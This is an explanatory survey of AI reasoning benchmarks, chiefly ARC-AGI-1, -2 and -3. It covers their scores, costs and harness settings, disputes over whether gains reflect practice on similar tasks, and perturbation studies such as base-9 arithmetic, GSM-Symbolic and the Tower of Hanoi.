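In test-time training, the developer starts with a network already trained on many grid puzzles and lets its parameters change again for each new task. The developer first creates more example pairs by altering the ones given in ways that preserve the puzzle. For instance, turning blue into orange in both grids of the first example above gives another valid example of the same rule. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the example outputs well, and the adjusted network predicts the output for the new input. Nobody writes the rule down, and it exists only as a change in the parameters.

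This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024. It also works with tiny networks that were never trained on text. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has 76,000 parameters and starts from random values on each puzzle. It searches for the most compact description of that puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the public puzzles, including the example pairs of the test tasks but not their answers. The whole run took an hour and a half.

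### Reasoning at length

OpenAI's o3 marked a change in December 2024 because it was a general-purpose reasoning model. It receives the digits and a short instruction, and it outputs a grid of digits. In its chain of reasoning, it can propose a rule, test it on the examples and propose another if the first doesn't fit, all without changing its parameters.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that a preview version of o3 scored 76% on a secret set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks at its low setting and 88% at its high setting. GPT-4.5, a large model without o3's chain of reasoning, scored 10.3%. ARC Prize (2025) put the cost of o3's low setting at $200 a task, compared with $0.25 for the test-time-training system that won the 2024 contest.

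Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. On this view, a longer chain allows more exploration and checking. The length can be far out of proportion to the puzzle. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### Proposing, testing and revising

Developers can also organise the trial and error from outside the model. In a refinement loop, a harness gives the model the example pairs and prompts it for a candidate rule, often as a short computer program. The harness tests the candidate on all the example inputs, reports the errors and prompts the model for a better version. In the invented task, "fill the column" would pass the first example but fail the second, and the harness would report that the cell above the red one should have stayed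 black. The loop ends when a candidate reproduces all the example outputs, and the harness then applies that candidate to the new input.

The example pairs are an imperfect check on a proposed rule, because it can fit every example and still fail on the new input, just as "return the last number" fitted every sorted list.

Poetiq, a developer, built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% in late 2025. ARC Prize (2025) verified the result and reported that the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $30. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop, because it improves a candidate solution step by step against the examples. In test-time training, the candidate is a set of parameters.

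### From 3% to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but changed the puzzles. ARC Prize removed every task that the 2020 contestants had solved, since brute-force search could evidently solve them, and added kinds of task that the reasoning models of early 2025 failed to solve. Some tasks combine several rules that affect one another. In others, the rule depends on context. For example, coloured cells might extend downwards on a plain grid but upwards on one with a grey border. In a third kind, small marks act as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out.

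At the launch, the 2024 contest winner's score fell from 53.5% to 3%, and the o3 preview's from 75.7% to an estimated 4%. Scores then rose quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by March 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July, at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called negligible. Later that month, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reported a result from a much cheaper model.

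| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ARChitects, winner of the 2024 contest | 3% | $0.25 |
| March 2025 | o3 preview, low setting | about 4% | $200 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop | 54% | about $30 |
| By March 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
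| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | "negligible" |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

Costs have fallen sharply as scores have risen. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Poetiq's loop had eight months earlier, at less than a seven-hundredth of the cost. When ARC Prize launched the set, it put the cost of human testers at $17 a task, mostly attendance fees, and guessed that people could do the work for $2 to $5 a task.

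The two contest winners worked under much tighter conditions than the commercial models. Their systems had no internet access and about $50 worth of computing for a whole submission, and ARC Prize scored them on a private set that no outside company had handled. It scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because it passes through the companies' servers. GPT-5.6's 92.5% therefore doesn't count in the contest, where the goal is 85% on the private set within the limits. No entry reached that goal in 2025. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize will go to the top score in 2026 because it is the contest's last year. Results are due in December.

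The cheapest approach uses no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a descendant of the program searches of 2020. It keeps the most promising programs, alters them and tests the results, rather than trying every sequence of operations. Hand-written pattern detectors indicate which operations are worth trying, and programs rank higher if they are short and make few errors on the examples. People can read the program it selects, unlike an adjusted network. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, the equivalent of 16 tasks out of 120, for $0.000035 a task.

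Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, which ran from 12.64% to 24.03%. The comparison is unreliable because AlexNot's score comes from the public evaluation set. ARC Prize designed its three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but developers can study the public tasks and adjust their operations and detectors to them, even unintentionally. A public score can therefore be too high by an unknown amount. Their other result is better evidence because it comes from the contest's leaderboard, which uses tasks the developers cannot see. AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53% there, which suggests that the symbolic search solves some puzzles that the neural network misses.

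### Practice or a general method

The ARC Prize Foundation does not accept that the frontier models' scores show they can reason about anything new. It says reasoning models work well when they have knowledge of the field and a verifier to check their answers, and grid puzzles meet both conditions. It also suspects that the models were trained on many similar puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green although nobody had given it the colour code.

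Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much of the gain this explains, and they grant that the models show some real fluid intelligence. They support the wider claim about knowledge and verifiers with the successes of 2025, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a programming contest. But developers also find it easiest to train models and measure success in those fields, so successes would appear there first even if the underlying ability were general.

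The opposing reading is that the models have learned a general method of guessing a rule, testing it on the examples and revising it in light of the errors. Practice in mathematics and programming could teach this as well as practice on grids could. Familiarity with the colour code would then matter little, just as a person who has done a hundred crosswords knows the conventions but still has to solve the next one. The foundation could answer that a model trained on millions of practice puzzles will have seen something very close to almost any new one. The disagreement therefore depends on how different the secret puzzles are from the nearest puzzle in training, which only the developers can find out.

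The company Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters only on ARC data. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It had no knowledge from the web and wrote no chain of reasoning, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 requires neither. The same approach scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas GPT-5.6 scored just five points lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. If practice on similar puzzles also explains GPT-5.6's score, that practice must have been far denser or must have taught it something that carries over to harder puzzles.

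A more direct test is to give the models puzzles from a source they have not trained on. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) did this with a new puzzle generator. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, that had received extra training for ARC solved 30% to 33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test inputs but only three to five of 30 generated tasks. The drop may mean that their skill doesn't transfer to puzzles from a new source, but a typical generated task also took up nearly twice as much text as a typical evaluation task, which may account for some or all of the drop. NVARC's network, with test-time training, did no worse on the new tasks, solving six of 30 against three of 18 public inputs. These samples are too small to settle whether the skill transfers.

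Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 to solve puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of 480 deliberately easy puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside, and to state the rule behind each answer in words. o3 got 77% of the answer grids right, compared with 73% for the people in the comparison group. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

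In one puzzle, for example, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer with a rule based on which colours occurred least often.

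So a correct grid is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because they received digits, in which one colour has a higher number than another, while the people saw pictures. When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures too, o3's accuracy fell to 6%, or 29% when it could run code. A substantial share of the models' stated rules still captured the intended idea, but the models had trouble reading the grids and applying the rules they had found.

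These results are weaker evidence for the practice explanation than they may appear. A model trained on many ARC puzzles should have learned that the digits are arbitrary labels, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted objects by colour number, which suggests that it had not. Its successor often wrote "Green (3)", which may mean that Google's later models were trained on more of these puzzles.

GPT-5.6 did well on ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer moves than the human baseline to carry out its solutions on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. As with the earlier format, there is disagreement over whether higher scores come from better reasoning or from training on similar tasks. ARC Prize credited the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July to stronger logical reasoning, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's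 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

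Better experiments are possible, and the easiest is to disguise the secret puzzles, for instance by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols or describing each grid as a list of objects and positions. A model with a general method should score almost as well, as long as the disguise doesn't make the grid harder to read. Swapping the colours would not be enough, because developers already do that to multiply their training examples. Researchers could also invent a new family of puzzles that also shows its rule by examples, match it to ARC-AGI-2 for length and for difficulty to people, and test the models before anyone publishes a sample. If the models scored much lower than on ARC-AGI-2, that would suggest they had relied on practice with grids.

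The most informative experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with grid puzzles in its data and once without, and compare the scores on ARC-AGI-2. Close scores would be strong evidence against the explanation that models do well because they have practiced on similar puzzles. Only a developer could do this, because it requires a second training run and a thorough search of the data for anything that resembles the puzzles.

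## Exploring an unknown environment without instructions

A grid puzzle gives the solver a few fixed examples and no way to get more. People learn about an unfamiliar machine or building by trying things, often without being told what to aim for. ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning with small games that, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), come without instructions, rules or stated goals. The best frontier model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and by November several had scored above 97%. Much of the argument about that rise is over what a model can remember between moves and how new the games were to it.

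### How a game works

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in which each cell has one of 16 colours. People see it as a picture, while models receive it as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Models are told in their prompt that they are playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning.

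Each game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that a player can sometimes finish it by luck. Later levels introduce new mechanics and combine them with the earlier ones, so a player who misunderstood something on the first level will usually get stuck.

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to test four abilities, which it calls exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. One of the first games, labelled ls20, requires all of them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to move around a map, change a symbol several times until it matches another object, and bring it to that object. New players don't know any of this, so they have to explore by pressing keys to see what moves. Modelling means using those observations to work out rules that predict what the next move will do, such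 as which places on the map change the symbol. The player then has to guess that the goal is a matching symbol, because the goal isn't shown on the screen. Finally, the player has to plan a route that makes the right changes in the right order, and revise the plan if the symbol comes out wrong.

### How the designers tried to keep the games new

The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on core knowledge priors. They gave the games four-character codes because a descriptive name might hint at the goal. They also checked the games for overlap and required each to have several mechanics instead of scaling up a single one.

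ARC Prize also had to make sure that a program couldn't win by trying moves blindly. In the summer of 2025, it ran a preview contest in which entrants could see three games and had to play three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and chose those more often. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. In one public game, it made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it found out what it could click on. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by random search.

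For the full release, the designers had programs play at random for up to a million steps and required that no level after the tutorial be winnable by chance. Their general limit was one random win in 10,000 attempts. Tutorials could be easier, and random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

ARC-AGI-3's strongest protection against practice is that most of its games are private. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the contest. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones.

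An early experiment suggests that the games differ. Researchers built harnesses using only three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest of the public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another.

### Scoring by moves

With the middle successful player's number of moves as the human baseline, the model's score for a level it completes is

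level score = min(1.15, human moves ÷ model's moves)²

and a level it doesn't complete scores zero. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise wasteful play. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the average. (The foundation puts the highest possible level score at 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after applying the limit and so allows about 132%.)

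The score for a game is a weighted average, in which the first level counts once, the second twice, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and a model completes four of them, using 1, 1, 2 and 2 times the human number of moves:

| Level | Weight | Moves compared with baseline | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1× | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1× | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2× | 0.25 | 0.75 |
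| 4 | 4 | 2× | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 4.75 |

The model scores 4.75/15, or about 32%, although it completed 80% of the levels. A second rule caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so high efficiency on the easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones. The final result is the unweighted average over all games.

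To save money, the testers stop a model when it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. This barely affects the scores, because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%.

In a game with six levels, the tutorial carries 1/21 of the weight. A model that completed every game's tutorial as efficiently as the baseline player, but no later level, would score at most 4.8%. The four frontier models that the foundation tested for the launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they couldn't reliably play even the tutorials well.

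### How models misread the games

The next two models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays to find out why for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so they analyzed it using separate runs that prompted it to explain itself.

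The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container and the key that applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook games for ones in their training data. Their reasoning referred to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves testing ideas from it. The designers had tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but a slight visual likeness was enough to mislead the models.

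In the third kind of error, a model completed a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while acting on the false theory that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

The two models also approached the games differently, which isn't visible in their scores. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

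ARC Prize didn't compare these errors with those of the people who failed, so it's hard to tell how specific the errors are to machines. Some of those people probably also mistook a game for a familiar one.

### What a model can remember between moves

Scores began to rise in the following months. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around then, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite models to carry information from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, so some of the early improvement may come from the new wording. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had completed before.

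OpenAI then argued that the test had underrated its model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of any record longer than 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell that is only about 43 grids.

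OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize replied that it deliberately avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

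When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra means keeping the private reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each reply:

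| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning. With the Standard harness, its score rose with reasoning effort, except that it was twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. But even with reasoning set to "none", the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That run can't have had much private reasoning to keep, so better handling of long histories presumably accounts for a good part of the gain.

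The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing ls20 doesn't forget every thought after each key press and have to continue from notes. When ARC Prize announced in April that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, it objected to help designed for these particular games. That objection doesn't apply to keeping a model's reasoning or summarising its history, because these are general features.

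Even Astra's lower score is probably better than the average person's. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from private games, which are harder for both people and machines. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but people's 42% success rate on those games makes its estimate plausible.

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that other developers caught up within weeks. Its table doesn't list the harness used for each score, so the later scores may not be comparable with those from before September.

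| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
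| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Many smaller models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can be good at inferring rules from given examples and still do very badly when it has to find the evidence itself.

Entrants in the ARC Prize 2026 contest, which rewards open-source solutions, also usually use small models. Tufa Labs won the first of two interim prizes, for work submitted by the end of June, with an open 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running short Python programs. The team found that hand-made tools lowered the model's performance. The second interim round closed on 30 September.

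### Fewer moves at a higher price

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize staff thought that an AI able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. They now describe a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a frontier model that has worked out the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

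However, Astra could reason between moves without lowering its score. A person with a time limit and more games to play will often find it quicker to press a key and see what happens than to stop and think. Part of Astra's advantage may therefore come from thinking more and experimenting less. It still learned the games from fewer observations than people did, which is what the score is meant to measure.

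Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It described each scene in its own shorthand, with symbols for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Others list the exact order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had already turned games into algebraic notation in July, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

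In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others for fighting, predicting patrols, and checking its predictions against what it saw. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had mostly failed to turn isolated observations into a model they could test and plan with. ARC Prize doesn't compare this experiment with the human results because the people tested had no programming tools or notepad.

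Both runs cost much more than hiring people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, because the model kept having to work things out again. ARC Prize puts the cost of a 90-minute human session at $115. A session covers about nine games, so each attempt costs $12.78. People succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games, which brings the cost of each solved game to about $35 including the bonus. Astra's $342 a game was about ten times as much.

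The two prices aren't comparable measures of effort, because the fee mostly pays for people's time and the model's price is whatever its developer charges. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a participant's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

### What Astra's score is evidence of

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. ARC Prize doesn't accept this, though it calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation. When it released the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

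The games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful observation is enough to establish a rule. Where chance plays a part, a player has to repeat an experiment before trusting the result. Every game also has a goal that its designer chose and that at least two people have reached. Someone starting a business or investigating a disease doesn't know whether their goal can be reached, and may have to decide what would count as success.

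Critics outside ARC Prize have focused on how OpenAI obtained its figures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points to the gap between the two harnesses and reports that OpenAI's announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft and 99.9% in the published version. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with slightly different settings to get the highest score.

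This criticism is weak for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the tests and reported 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so the change may only reflect a switch between these settings. Quoting the best of six runs makes a model look better, but the worst of the six here still scored 96.7%.

A more serious objection, which also applied to the grid puzzles, is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation wants its official results to come from systems without such preparation, but it can't inspect the developers' data. The format had been public since July 2025, and Opus 5's uneven results on the Witness games had already raised the same suspicion about Anthropic. Three developers' models rose rapidly to nearly 100%, which could be because developers had started training on similar games. It could also be because models had become better at long tasks in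 general and ARC Prize had changed how it tests them.

If practice does explain Astra's score, Astra must have learned something fairly general from it, because it completed nearly all of 55 private games designed to be unlike the public ones. It may have learned a method for exploring small grid worlds, such as testing each control, writing down the rules and looking for whatever marks the end of a level. It is unclear whether that method would help in an environment that looks quite different. Live Science notes that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Astra the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index. The equal scores are weak evidence against a broad leap in ability, because the index combines many kinds of test and a large gain in one ability might not change it much.

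With Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It did not announce an ARC-AGI-4 at that time.

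## Changed, easy and unanswerable questions

Outsiders cannot tell how much practice on similar puzzles contributed to the models' high scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, because only the developers can search the training data. Researchers can instead take a problem that a model was almost certainly trained on and change it so that the original answer is wrong. Other tests use questions so easy that practice should hardly matter, or questions that have no answer.

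### Altering a known problem

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues set GPT-4 sums in unusual number systems. In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten, so the same sum has a different answer:

- In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is 10 in base 9. Write 0 and carry 1.
- In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
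- The carried 1 goes in front, so the answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, or 9 × 9, which is 100 in base 9.

GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 and far worse in base 9, although the method differs only in when to carry. It did better on simpler exercises in base 9, such as counting on past a carry, so it hadn't just misunderstood the notation. Its performance also dropped when knights and bishops swapped starting squares in chess, and when it had to use a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. These drops are good evidence that GPT-4 relied on practice, but much weaker evidence that people don't, because people who have only ever added in base 10 would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9.

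A smaller change keeps the method of solution the same and varies only details that shouldn't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school mathematics questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores varied from one version to the next, and tended to fall when the numbers changed. They fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, including five that are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

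The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes such results as robustness failures, in which a model's apparently adequate performance proves unstable under small changes. The models in the Apple experiment are now old, but newer models show the effect too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Rewording the questions cut the models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The paper also estimates that at least 13.8% of the exam's questions had leaked into training data, and attributes much of the drop to the reworded questions being less familiar.

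That explanation doesn't fit all the paper's results. The paper ranks science and technical subjects as the most contaminated, but the largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics. Legal questions often depend on exact wording, so rewording may have made some of them harder or changed what they asked. Testing people on both versions of the questions would help separate the two explanations.

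### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Apple researchers varied the length of problems in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models solved small towers but failed completely above a certain size. Near that size, they began to write shorter chains of reasoning. Giving them the correct procedure barely helped.

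The paper drew wide attention as evidence that these models do not really reason. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test required models to write out every move, and that the solutions for the largest towers were longer than the models could output. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote one that worked. He also pointed out that the test marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three.

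Both criticisms are correct, but they don't explain all of the failures. Some models made mistakes on towers whose solutions would easily have fitted in an answer. One model that could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi made a mistake within a few moves on a small, solvable river crossing. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and the river puzzle is less common, so familiarity is a likely explanation for the difference.

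### How small errors compound

Long solutions are also fragile for a simple mathematical reason. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, then it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
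| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve a ten-disc tower in about 36% of its attempts. Its success rate can therefore collapse suddenly as the puzzle grows, even if its ability doesn't suddenly decline.

The same formula shows how a small improvement can look like a breakthrough. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. At an error rate of 1% the length is 69 steps, and at 0.1% it is 690. This may partly explain why time horizons such as METR's have grown so fast.

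Real models can check their work, and even crude checking helps a great deal. Suppose a model with a 1% error rate attempts each step three times and takes the majority answer. If its errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 74%. Voting helps much less if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *Solving a million-step LLM task with zero errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by giving the model each move as a separate small question.

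### Recovering a hidden formula term by term

The hidden formulas that Koplow and colleagues generate at random avoid two of the problems with the Tower of Hanoi. A model is very unlikely to have seen the formula before, and it only has to answer with three numbers, so an output limit can't explain a wrong answer.

Each formula takes a row of switches and a row of 12 data bits, with every switch and bit set to 0 or 1. Each term multiplies one switch by three data bits, so it equals 1 only if the switch and all three bits are 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

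A smaller, invented example has four data bits, v1 to v4, and each term uses two of them. The first two terms are already known to be a1 · v1 · v2 and a2 · v2 · v3, where a1 and a2 are switches. The solver must find the third term, whose switch is on in every example. All later terms are switched off.

| a1, a2 | v1, v2, v3, v4 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

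In the top row, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. These two alone would give an output of 1, but the output is 0, so the third term must also be 1. Its two data bits are therefore among v1, v2 and v4, the bits that are 1 in this row. By the same reasoning, they are also among v2, v3 and v4, the bits that are 1 in the bottom row. Only v2 and v4 are in both lists, so the third term is a3 · v2 · v4.

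In the real test, the model gets 32 such rows and up to 255 known terms. About half the known terms are active in any row, so solving the longest problems by hand takes about 4,000 small evaluations. An error in one term flips the row's result, and a second error flips it back. If a model evaluated each term with 99% accuracy, it would get a row with 128 active terms right only about 54% of the time, little better than chance.

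Koplow and colleagues tested two frontier models from mid-2026, with and without the ability to run code. Each question has 220 possible answers, so random guessing succeeds about 0.45% of the time.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
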